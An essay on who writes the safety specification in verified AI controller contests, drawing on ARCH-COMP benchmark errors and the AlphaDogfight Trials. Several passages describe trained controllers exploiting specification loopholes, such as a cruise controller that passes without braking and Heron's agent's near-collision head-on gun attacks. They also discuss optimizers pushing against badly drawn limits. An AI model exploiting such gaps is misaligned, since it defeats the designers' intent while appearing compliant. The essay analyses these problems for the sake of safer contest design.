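# Who writes the safety specification in a verified AI controller contest

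## What a verified controller contest checks, and how its specification can be wrong

In a verified controller contest, teams submit programs that steer a simulated physical system, along with machine-checkable evidence that those programs meet a safety requirement. Each program, called a controller, is now often a neural network. It reads the state of the system (such as a car's speed and the distance to the car in front) and chooses the next action. Control engineers call the system the plant, and they use the same word for the equations that model it. The safety requirement is written as a formal specification, which is a statement in mathematical logic of which behaviours of controller and plant together are acceptable. Most specifications have several clauses, each of which a computer can check separately.

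Ordinary contests judge a controller on simulated runs, and a controller can do well on all of them and still fail on the next. A proof covers every run that the model allows, but it shows only that the controller meets the specification as written. The people who want the car to be safe may never have written down everything they intend. Any difference between the specification and their intent is a specification error, which the controller inherits even if its proof is flawless, so it matters who writes the specification.

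### What a team hands in

Take a car that follows another car along a single lane. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved a neural network safe in this role. Their theorem has roughly this shape:

initial conditions → after any number of rounds of (controller, then plant): gap > 0

This means that if the two cars start in a permitted state, some space always remains between them, however many times the controller acts and the physics runs. The plant here is a pair of equations for how the gap and the relative speed change, plus a rule that the controller acts at least every T seconds. In a contest, the team would supply the controller, and whoever writes the specification would supply the starting states, the plant model and the condition on the gap.

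Teuber and colleagues first prove that any driver who follows a loose strategy never crashes. The strategy always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations when the gap and the speed satisfy certain conditions. They then check that the network picks a permitted action in every state the first proof covers. The result holds for unlimited time. Many other tools follow the car for only a fixed number of seconds, which is awkward for cruise control because its safety should not depend on the length of the trip.

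A team can submit a certificate instead of a proof that a human could follow. Dalrymple (2024) describes this more general idea in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A certificate is enough extra data about an answer for a very simple program to confirm it. Humans can verify that program by hand, and a bad certificate fails its check, so a powerful AI system that nobody trusts can search for the proof. If the certificate passes, the organizers learn that the submitted controller meets the given specification in the given model.

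### Temporal logic, read aloud

A car that keeps its distance now and crashes in a minute is not safe, so the specification needs a way to talk about time. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "in the next step" to ordinary logic. The simplest clause for the following car is

always (gap > 0)

or, aloud, "at every moment there is some space between the cars". A more demanding clause comes from German traffic law, which Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, turn into logic for an automated car:

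always (a car is ahead → the gap exceeds the safe distance)

The arrow stands for "if … then". Aloud: "at every moment, if there is a car ahead, then the gap is larger than the safe distance." The statute only asks for a distance large enough to stop in when the car ahead brakes suddenly, so somebody has to turn "large enough" into a number. Lin and colleagues use

safe distance = v²/2b − w²/2c + v·t

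where v is the car's own speed and b its hardest braking, w and c are the same two quantities for the car ahead, and t is the reaction time. It is the car's own braking distance, minus the leader's, plus the ground it covers before the brakes come on. They set t to 0.4 seconds and b to 6 metres per second squared. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second. If the leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 16 metres; if it can brake at 10, about 21. Those five metres are invisible to anyone who reads only the clause.

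The third formula has a deadline in it. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) gives the following car a "time-gap mode", in which it should settle at a chosen headway, meaning the gap divided by the speed:

always (time-gap mode → two steps later, the headway is within 0.2 of 2.4)

In words, the formula is "whenever the car is in time-gap mode, its headway two steps later is between 2.2 and 2.6." Engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL) for real-valued quantities such as speeds and gaps. STL operators can carry time limits like "within 5 seconds", and STL treats a comparison such as "speed > 100" as a signal that switches between true and false as the car drives.

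### Assumptions and guarantees

Two of these three clauses are conditional, and so is the theorem about the neural network. A conditional specification makes an assumption about the environment and states a guarantee that the controller must meet when the assumption holds. Teuber and colleagues guarantee that the gap always stays positive, assuming, among other things, that the car in front holds a constant speed.

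*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits traffic rules into a premise about the surroundings and a conclusion, and puts the exceptions into the premise. The law is vaguest in its exceptions. For example, the German distance rule applies only "generally". A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles that word with two formulas, one true only when a car certainly obeys the rule and the other only when it certainly breaks it. The cases in between stay open. The paper's partial definition of when the rule surely applies leaves out convoys and speeds of 10 metres per second or less.

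### The gatekeeper arrangement

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same ingredients for AI systems in general. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the following car, this is the plant model, including its assumptions about the other driver. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee may be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

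The specification can only refer to things the world model represents. Without a world model, it can only constrain how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, so it can't express "no collision", which is a condition on cars. The definition also calls for the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and for the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The framework therefore addresses who should write the specification, but leaves open how to translate the results of deliberation into formal logic.

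Dalrymple uses the term "gatekeeper" for a component that applies this test to another AI system. It lets an action through only if it can show that the action meets the specification under the world model. Lin and colleagues built something close to a gatekeeper for cars. A language model ranks a few manoeuvres, such as "decelerate, keep the lane". The verifier translates each into temporal logic, adds the formal traffic rules, and computes the states the car could reach without breaking any of them. If no such states remain at some point before the end of the planning period, it rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next. If no manoeuvre passes, the car carries out a fail-safe plan, typically braking to a standstill.

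In tests on 800 recorded urban scenes, the verifier found a safe manoeuvre among the model's top three in 99.8% of cases on average. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of that test because many of the recorded human drivers broke them.

A gatekeeper also needs a fallback for when its assumptions fail on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that detects signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a backup controller, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. A contest can include both, but someone still has to specify what the backup must achieve.

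### Three designs

The organizers can fix the formal text. Every team then proves the same statement, which makes the scores comparable.

Alternatively, each team writes its own specification and proves that its controller meets it. This could produce better specifications, because a team that has spent months on the problem may notice requirements the organizers missed. But teams may also write weak specifications, since those are easier to prove.

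The organizers can instead get the requirements from people who know the domain, such as test drivers or brake engineers, and have someone else translate them into logic. This process, called elicitation, is meant to keep the specification faithful to the domain. The translation is an added step, and the expert who stated a requirement often cannot read the resulting formula.

Few contests have yet scored verified AI controllers directly, so the evidence on these designs comes from similar contests. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four verification tools worked on twelve fixed problems, including one on car-following. The neural networks came with the problems, and the organizers deliberately did not rank the results. *Results of the 2024 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, 2025) covers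 a contest that compares driving software from different teams. It scores efficiency, safety, comfort and compliance with selected traffic rules, but does not require proof.

### How a specification goes wrong

The simplest error is to omit a clause. If the specification for the following car contains only the safe-distance rule, a controller that brakes hard at random on an empty road satisfies it. The rules that Lin and colleagues formalize include a separate clause against abrupt braking without reason, and a contest organizer could easily forget that clause.

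Omissions also seem to be common. *Automated Prototype Generation from Formal Requirements Model* (2018) reports that when its authors validated their requirements for four ordinary software systems, they found 99 errors in the conditions they had written and 173 items they had left out. Only 28 of the 173 were invariants, the "always" statements usually used for safety clauses, so the ratio of omissions to errors may not carry over to controllers.

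An omission can also make a specification too strict. Lin and colleagues' running example leaves out, for simplicity, the condition about another car having just cut in. Read literally, a careful driver violates the shortened formula as soon as another car cuts in close ahead.

A second source of trouble is the mistranslation of a correct sentence. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One of them, who had a background in formal logic, answered

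within 30 seconds (speed > 100 → for the next 20 seconds, speed > 100)

The formula is true of every car, including a parked one, although it looks right. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a single moment at or below 100 satisfies the formula. If the car stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the formula holds at the start. Replacing the arrow with "and" would have made it correct.

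In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and 29 researchers and found that translating English into logic produced more errors than reading formulas or judging examples. The project began when two of the team attended a robotics talk whose introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

Language models make the same kind of mistake. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 written requirements to six models from 2025, and the best model got 83% right on the first attempt. Newer models may well do better. The most common defect in the faulty formulas was a dropped phrase, with 32 cases. Another 23 formulas could be true even when the requirement was violated. Those 23 are the worst kind for a contest, because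 teams would at least complain about a formula that was too strict.

The formula can also be correct while the model behind it does not match the simulator or the road. In the theorem of Teuber and colleagues, the front car never changes speed, so the same controller may crash in a simulator where the front car brakes hard, without contradicting the theorem. Timing causes subtler mismatches, for instance when a proof has the controller reacting continuously but the simulator lets it act only ten times a second.

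Contradictory clauses are hard to notice because they can be compatible most of the time. Lin and colleagues ran into a real case when their car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second behind another vehicle. The car could slow down in its lane without hitting anything. But if the car ahead had braked suddenly, only abrupt braking would have avoided a collision, so the car could not satisfy the safe-distance clause without violating the clause against abrupt braking. No manoeuvre passed, and the fail-safe stop took over. Their specification permits this stop because it defines justified braking as braking that is part of a fail-safe action. A contest specification without this exception would fail every controller from that starting state. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at Bosch, 51% of participants rated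 inconsistent specifications as hard to identify.

Controllers can sometimes pass verification even when clauses in the specification contradict each other. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) points out that "if P then Q" and "if P then not Q" are consistent as long as P is false. If P is "a car is ahead" and Q is "the controller brakes", a controller meets both clauses as long as it never has a car ahead of it.

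That is vacuous satisfaction, which means meeting a conditional requirement only because its condition never becomes true. It can happen without a contradiction. For example, if a bug in the plant model keeps the front car from ever appearing, every controller in the contest satisfies the safe-distance rule. Hardware and software engineers have known about the problem for decades. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the detection methods to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues, and notes that commercial model checkers, which test a formula against every behaviour of a model, now routinely check for vacuity.

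Automatic checks catch some specification errors. The tool that Dokhanchi and colleagues built flags formulas that are always true or never true, redundant clauses, and parts of a formula that make no difference. It can also find recorded runs that pass vacuously. These checks compare the specification with itself or with the system's behaviour. They don't compare it with the intent, which exists only in people's heads, so they miss omitted clauses and mistranslations that produce a sensible formula with the wrong meaning.

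### Honest errors and loopholes

All of these errors can occur without anyone trying to exploit the specification. A loophole is a specification error that lets a controller pass while behaving in a way the intent forbids. Only the lax errors can be loopholes, since the over-strict ones only reject good controllers. How much harm the lax errors do depends on how hard something searches for them. A human engineer who designs a cruise controller by hand will probably not make it brake at random, even if no clause forbids it.

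Teuber and colleagues note that a network may learn to balance braking against other goals, such as not falling behind. Training then pushes the network as close to the limits of the specification as it can get, even where somebody has drawn a limit in the wrong place. For example, the formula for certain violations of the German distance rule does not apply at 10 metres per second or below. In traffic moving at 9 metres per second, a controller could drive a metre behind the car ahead without the formula registering a violation. A controller might also make the specification's assumptions false by its own actions.

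Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification for a strong optimizer may have to be highly accurate. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimize eventually stops. A pass-or-fail clause has that property. But if a contest then ranks the passing controllers by speed, comfort or fuel use, teams have a reason to keep optimizing, and a team that finds a gap in the specification can rank higher by exploiting it. Organizers could respond with hidden clauses, requirements they fix in advance but withhold from the teams until submissions are final.

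## Organizer-written specifications: the ARCH-COMP neural network controller benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, the competition where four tools worked on twelve fixed problems, is close to a verified controller contest whose organizers write the specifications. It is part of a yearly workshop on verifying physical systems, and its category for neural network controllers has run since 2019. Each problem, or benchmark, consists of a plant model, one or more trained networks, a set of starting states and a requirement stated in a few lines of text.

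For the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues kept all twelve benchmarks from the year before, partly because several remain unsolved and partly to show progress from year to year. Participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join. Every tool runs on the same server, and the code is public. The organizers and participants overlap, since the developers of all four tools are among the report's authors. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the compromises made in choosing the benchmarks may favour some tools.

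The tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) all use reachability analysis. Each tool starts from the whole set of initial states and computes, step by step, a region certain to contain every state the system can reach. If that region never touches a forbidden state, the tool has verified the requirement. But the region usually also includes some states the system can't reach, so touching a forbidden state doesn't prove that the system can reach it. To falsify the requirement, the tool must find an actual run that breaks it. If it can't, it reports "unknown".

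ARCH-COMP compares tools on fixed controllers and does not rank them. A weak requirement does little harm in this setting, because proving it about a given network can still be hard. A requirement that the network violates is useful because it exposes a tool that wrongly reports a proof. If organizers used the same requirements to score controllers, the networks would vary, and the requirements would determine which ones count as safe. Some of the ARCH-COMP requirements are too weak for this, and one is impossible to meet from some of its starting states.

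### A cruise controller that never brakes

The adaptive cruise control benchmark has a car following another along a straight road. Both cars obey the same equations:

rate of change of position = speed

rate of change of speed = acceleration

rate of change of acceleration = −2 · acceleration + 2 · command − 0.0001 · speed²

The command is the acceleration that the controller asks for. The car approaches it with a lag of about half a second, and the last term is a little air drag. The lead car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car starts at 10 to 11 metres and 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Neither is accelerating. Then the lead car brakes with a command of −2. The following car's network acts every 0.1 seconds, and for the next 5 seconds it must maintain

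gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 · own speed

All four tools verified the organizers' network, in times between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

Suppose a team instead submits a controller that holds its starting speed and ignores the car ahead. In the worst case it starts at 11 metres and 30.2 metres per second, with the lead car at 90 metres and 32 metres per second, so the gap is 79 metres. Leaving out drag for the moment, the lead car's acceleration after t seconds is

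−2 · (1 − e^(−2t))

Integrating once gives its speed, and integrating again gives the distance it covers:

speed = 32 − 2t + (1 − e^(−2t))

distance = 33t − t² − ½ · (1 − e^(−2t))

The following car covers 30.2t in the same time. After about two seconds the exponential term has almost vanished, which leaves

gap ≈ 79 + 33t − t² − 0.5 − 30.2t = 78.5 + 2.8t − t²

At 5 seconds the gap is 78.5 + 14 − 25 = 67.5 metres, and drag on the lead car reduces it to about 67. The required gap is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.3 metres. The controller passes with almost 15 metres to spare, and every other permitted start is easier.

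If the lead car keeps braking after the window closes, the run continues like this (with drag included):

| Time (s) | Lead car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| 1.4 | 30.1 | 80.5 | 52.3 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 67.0 | 52.3 |
| 6.6 | 19.5 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| 10.3 | 12.2 | 0 | 52.3 |

The controlled car breaks the gap rule 1.6 seconds after the window closes. At about 10.3 seconds, it hits the lead car with a speed difference of 18 metres per second (65 kilometres per hour).

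The benchmark's description gives the following car a set speed of 30 metres per second, but no clause requires the controller to stay near it. A controller that speeds up can pass: with a steady command of 0.8 metres per second squared, the car reaches 33.8 metres per second by the end of the window, when the gap is about 58.8 metres and the rule requires at least 57.3. A controller that brakes to a standstill also passes.

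The description also presents the benchmark as a check for a collision within 5 seconds. Even from the worst starting state, the following car would have to accelerate at about 6.5 metres per second squared the whole time and reach almost 60 metres per second to cause one, which practically any controller avoids. The organizers deserve credit for the gap rule, which is much stricter than "no collision", but the cars start so far apart that it hardly constrains the controller either.

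A 7-second window would catch the controller that never brakes, and organizers could announce it or keep it hidden. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, give the same starting ranges, gap rule and window, so the text has stayed the same for at least five years. They also note that some methods cover unlimited time, such as barrier certificates, which are functions that define a boundary the system can never cross. All the tools in their edition used a fixed time limit.

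### Requirements cut to fit the tools

The short windows and narrow starting ranges probably reflect what the tools can prove. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) tests this directly by comparing a new method with four established tools on a modified version of ARCH-COMP's single pendulum benchmark. All of them worked when the starting angle varied by 0.2 radians. When it varied by a full radian, only the new method kept its computed region from growing uncontrollably, and it needed 40 minutes. The established tools could have handled the wider range by splitting the starting set into pieces (160 in one tool's case), but that becomes computationally demanding for systems with many variables.

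The 2026 results show the same problem. CORA verified the cart-pole balancing benchmark only after shrinking every starting range to 40% of its width. With four variables, that leaves under 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor benchmark only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower than the official ones, so its official result is "unknown".

Narrow ranges cause a different problem for a contest between controllers. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car always starts faster than the car behind it, so a pass provides no evidence about the more dangerous case of closing in on slower traffic. In the benchmark with a simple steered vehicle, the starting position varies by 0.05 in each direction and the heading by 0.01 radians. A team could meet that specification with a controller that hardly reacts to anything and replays one good manoeuvre.

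Some tools also change the problem. In the official descriptions, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. immrax can't model this, so it treats every benchmark as if the network reacted continuously. This reverses the result on the single pendulum, whose angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onward. With the same formula and network, three tools verified this requirement for the sampled controller, while immrax found a run of the continuous version in which the angle drops to 1 radian too late.

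In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) attribute a second disagreement, on a benchmark about a rotating body, to the same cause. The specification's wording may also have contributed. It requires the system to avoid a small set of states for 3 seconds, but the 2026 text then adds: "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Three tools show that it does hold. The results table lists immrax's result as "falsified", although the accompanying paragraph reports a successful verification. If the contest awarded points for this benchmark, its organizers would have to decide what the quoted sentence means.

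In 2021, the tool Verisig used a different cruise control network with adjusted starting ranges. Johnson and colleagues give the lead car's starting speed as 32 to 30.05, a range that contains no numbers. The upper end was presumably meant to be 32.05. An automatic checker that took the printed range literally would accept any controller, because a specification is vacuously satisfied when there is no starting state to test.

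### The aircraft benchmark

VerticalCAS is a simplified collision avoidance system for airliners. Once a second, one of nine neural networks picks an advisory for the pilot, such as "do not descend" or "climb at least 1500". The pilot then accelerates the aircraft upward or downward until it complies. Sasaki and colleagues give the climb rates in feet per second, as the 2021 report did, but 1500 feet per second (about 457 metres per second) is faster than sound.

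VerticalCAS comes from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019). Their paper, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, uses feet per minute. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which works with a later version of the system, uses the same unit. The benchmark code in JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)* also handles the units correctly. It stores the climb rate in feet per second and multiplies it by 60 before checking whether the aircraft complies.

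The unit matters because the simulated pilot stops accelerating on reaching the advised rate. If the threshold were 1500 feet per second, the pilot would never reach it and would keep pulling up for as long as the advisory lasted. The error has spread to the hybrid zonotope paper, which applies thresholds of 1500 and 2500 to climb rates between −100 and 100 and remarks that the aircraft never complies with the stronger advisories. The paper still found a violation, as do tools that use the correct unit, so its verdict may well be right even though it analysed a slightly different system.

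There may be another unit error in the code. JuliaReach takes the climb rate in feet per second and divides it by 5,000 before passing it to the networks. In the original paper, the climb rate runs from −2500 to 2500 feet per minute, a range exactly 5,000 wide, which suggests that the input should be in feet per minute. If so, when an aircraft descends at 1,170 feet per minute, its controller receives a value that corresponds to almost level flight.

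The 2026 report also has a sign error in its equation for the time left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. That time should fall by one each second, as it does in the 2021 equations, but the 2026 equations make it rise.

A more serious problem is that the requirement stops checking before a near mid-air collision could occur. The text defines such a collision as two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, but the formula tests only the vertical distance, at each of the first ten seconds. The encounter starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so the test ends 15 seconds too early. A controller can pass by keeping 101 feet of vertical distance for ten seconds, even if it then steers into the other aircraft's path. Julian and Kochenderfer ran their analysis down to the moment when horizontal separation ends, which is when vertical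 distance matters.

The same formula is also too strict. In one of the benchmark's starting states, the aircraft descends at 25.5 feet per second towards an intruder 129 feet below. The strongest climb available to the pilot is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the controller orders that climb at once, the vertical distance after two seconds is

129 − 2 × 25.5 + 2 × 10.73 ≈ 99.5 feet

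This misses the requirement by half a foot. The benchmark has four starting speeds. At the fastest, 28.5 feet per second, the result is 93.5 feet. No controller can meet the requirement at either of these speeds, although the aircraft are still 23 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The three tools run on the benchmark correctly report violations at both. In a contest between controllers, every team would fail half the benchmark for reasons unrelated to safety.

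The benchmark leaves out delayed pilot response, a hazard the original paper examined. Julian and Kochenderfer call it unreasonable to assume that a pilot reacts at once. They found that their safety guarantee no longer held with delays of up to three seconds, because the pilot could still be following an old advisory after the system had reversed it. Forbidding the system to reverse more than once restored the guarantee. In the benchmark the pilot always reacts immediately, so a controller with this flaw would not score any lower.

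### Limits that moved

The organizers do revise their texts. On the page for the 2020 benchmarks, verivital's *ARCH-COMP2020*, they send users to the 2021 versions because those fix typos and other minor issues. Between 2021 and 2026, several requirements also became easier:

| Benchmark | 2021 text | 2021 result | 2026 text | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | starting angle 1.0 to 1.2 | violated | starting angle 1.0 to 1.175 | verified by three tools, falsified by immrax |
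| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | angles and speeds from −1.0 to 1.7 | violated | from −1.7 to 2 | verified by two tools, unknown for CORA |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | angles and speeds from −0.5 to 1.5 | violated | from −1.5 to 1.5 | violated |
| Airplane | sideways position within 0.5 | violated | within 1 | violated |

Sasaki and colleagues list the new limits without giving a reason. A likely reason is that a tool competition needs some requirements that are true and some that are false, and in 2021 all of these were false. Changing the limits is sensible for comparing tools, but if the table were used to judge controllers, two of them would have gone from unsafe to safe because someone changed the limits. The "less robust" double pendulum network now passes and the "more robust" one fails, because they are checked against different limits over different lengths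 of time.

### Letting the participants choose

Teams have more say in VNN-COMP, a related international competition for verifying neural networks. Participants propose benchmarks, and the tool teams then vote on them. In 2025 the organizers fixed the final lists about three weeks before the last submission deadline, and every tool in a track had the same list. *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen, 2025) defines a task as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs, and a time limit. There is no plant, so a typical task is to show that small changes to an image cannot change its label.

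Teams in a controller contest could propose clauses for the specification and vote on them. Rivals have a strong motive to find each other's weaknesses, so a team could propose a clause that its own controller meets and its rivals' controllers break. But if most teams' controllers never look beyond 5 seconds, most teams will vote against a 10-second window. The organizers would probably need the power to keep a clause that the teams voted down.

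### The case for fixed texts

Despite all these errors, organizer-written specifications are useful because a fixed text makes results comparable, which is hard to get any other way. JuliaReach needed 40 minutes for the "less robust" double pendulum in 2025 and 14 minutes in 2026. The text and the server stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the software. A controller contest with a fixed specification could also compare this year's entries with last year's.

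A single public specification is also easier to check than twenty private ones. Anyone can find the errors above by comparing the reports with the original paper and the code, and a correction helps every team. In the software verification competition SV-COMP, organizers and participants routinely review the tasks together after the deadline for contributing them. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* records that they removed some programs, including ones with no property encoded, and repaired others without changing the intended result.

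Public scrutiny has not been enough to keep errors out of ARCH-COMP, where the wrong unit was in print in 2021 and again in 2026. One reason may be that participants work from the code and seldom need the prose. Another is that nobody looks for loopholes, because the networks are fixed and nobody would gain from finding one. A team that trains an agent to satisfy the rules has a strong reason to look.

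A machine-readable specification would remove some of these errors. Sasaki and colleagues report that the requirements are still in a plain text file, and they want a standard format that also covers the starting states and the control interval. ARCH-COMP's falsification category, in which tools search for inputs that break a requirement, already uses temporal logic with time bounds (Khandait 2025, in *ARCH-COMP 2025*). A formal language would have forced someone to decide what the rotating-body benchmark requires, but it would not have flagged the 5-second window.

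Each correction to the specification also makes old scores harder to interpret and compare with new ones. Organizers can reduce this problem by numbering the specification's versions, archiving every submitted controller, and rechecking the old controllers whenever the specification changes. A recheck takes seconds or minutes on most of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks.

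## Organizer rules and trained agents: the AlphaDogfight Trials

ARCH-COMP's networks are fixed, but in the AlphaDogfight Trials eight teams trained their own controllers under the organizers' rules. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran this simulated air combat contest from September 2019 to August 2020 to find out whether AI agents could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. The organizers counted the agents' wins, and DARPA did not ask for proofs.

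*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena by extending JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, to pit two F-16 fighters against each other. APL also wrote practice opponents, ranging from one that flew straight and level to one that learned by playing against copies of itself, and gave the teams early versions before the first event. The teams included a university institute, several small companies and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They fought APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, fought each other in May, and competed in a three-day final in August.

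### What counted as a kill

The simulated F-16s had no trigger. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the agent's nose, one degree to either side. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's entry and give the rate:

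damage per second = (3000 − distance in feet) / 2500

A second at 500 feet therefore did two and a half times as much damage as a second at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet, a limit pilots call the hard deck. If both aircraft survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. The rules Pope and colleagues list include no penalty for a near miss or a collision, and damage does not depend on the direction of the attack.

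The agents received the position, velocity, attitude and health of both aircraft, without sensor noise. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who co-hosted the final, told Aviation Today (2020) that this never happens in a real theatre of war.

### The head-on attack

Two aircraft that fly straight at each other pass through the whole scoring zone. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander estimates that a gun has about three seconds to hit in such a pass. That implies a closing speed of roughly 830 feet per second, which leaves 0.6 seconds before a collision when the aircraft are 500 feet apart. The last 300 feet of the scoring zone account for 12% of the pass but 23% of the available damage, so the formula rewards an agent for holding its course.

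The agent also has to aim well, because the cone is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet and only 17 feet across at 500 feet. Human pilots rarely attempt the shot, but an agent with perfect information and fine control can make it repeatedly.

The agent from Heron Systems, a small company, based its tactics on this. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent turned towards its enemy at once, flew directly at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It won 213 fights against other agents and lost 16.

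Lockheed Martin's agent also attacked head-on, but it seemed to break off inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange. In the final it landed 7% more shots than Heron's agent, from farther away on average, and lost 16 kills to 4. Pope and colleagues suspect that they caused this caution by training the agent with ten times the normal health. They had also written a penalty for coming too close from behind. The printed formula instead penalizes distances above 800 feet, which may only be a mistake in the paper.

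Heron's agent then fought an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, who flew with replica controls and a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five fights, and the Navy commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the pilot. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat Banger 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's method.

### The rules that pilots train under

Pilots who practise dogfights in real aircraft follow written safety rules. The current rules are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), which replaced the July 2020 edition. The manual defines the direction of an attack by its aspect, which is 0 degrees from directly behind the target and 180 degrees from directly ahead.

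| | Air Force training rule | AlphaDogfight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between fighters | normally at least 500 feet | none |
| Gun attacks from ahead | stop if the aspect exceeds 135° inside 9,000 feet | damage counts from any direction |
| Meeting head-on | each aircraft normally clears to the right | none |
| Lowest altitude | 5,000 feet above ground for unlimited manoeuvring | 1,000 feet |

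The first two rules already applied in 2020. *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article about the final, names both rules and confirms that the simulation did not include them.

The rule on gun attacks would have eliminated Heron's tactic by itself, since the simulated gun reaches only 3,000 feet. Adding it would have taken a little translation. The manual tells pilots to cease firing, but these agents had no trigger, so a clause about firing would have had nothing to refer to. The organizers would have needed something like

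always (aspect > 135° and distance < 9,000 feet → no damage counts)

The separation rule is easier to write, as "always (distance ≥ 500 feet)", but harder to score. An agent can't guarantee that distance if its opponent tries to fly into it, so the organizers would also have had to decide which aircraft was at fault.

### Loophole or simplification?

The head-on attack was arguably a loophole. The trials prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme meant to build pilots' trust in AI, and few pilots would trust a wingman that passes within 100 feet of them. Banger told Aviation Week that his training made him uncomfortable in such positions and that the AI would exploit this. The Center for Public Integrity adds a reason that also applies in combat: a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris, a risk that no scoring rule covered.

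But the people in charge did not treat the tactic as cheating. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, told Aviation Week that both aircraft, including the human pilot's, "were violating routinely" the limits on distance and gun angle. Those limits protect people in training and would not apply in a war. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot at a real enemy. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". The Washington Times (2024) reported that the simulator's AI had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

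The missing separation rule was more likely a deliberate simplification than a loophole. A loophole allows behaviour that the intent forbids, and in 2020 the intent was to win simulated gunfights. However, Javorsek spoke after the final, so his remark doesn't show that anyone considered a separation rule when writing the scoring rules. The omission would have been a loophole if DARPA had used the same scores to pick an agent to fly near people.

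The hard deck is a useful comparison because the scoring did include it. Ben Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, told Aviation Week that in earlier trials its agents broke the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations. That lost them fights, so the team focused on eliminating violations for the final. Banger took the last fight down to the minimum altitude to provoke a mistake, and the agent stayed above it. The team had trained an agent that respected this limit, where violations lost points, even though it ignored another limit that carried no penalty. This is only one case, but one would expect the same of any optimizer that trains on published rules.

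### Adding the missing rules

In December 2022, ACE moved its agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In September 2023, the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

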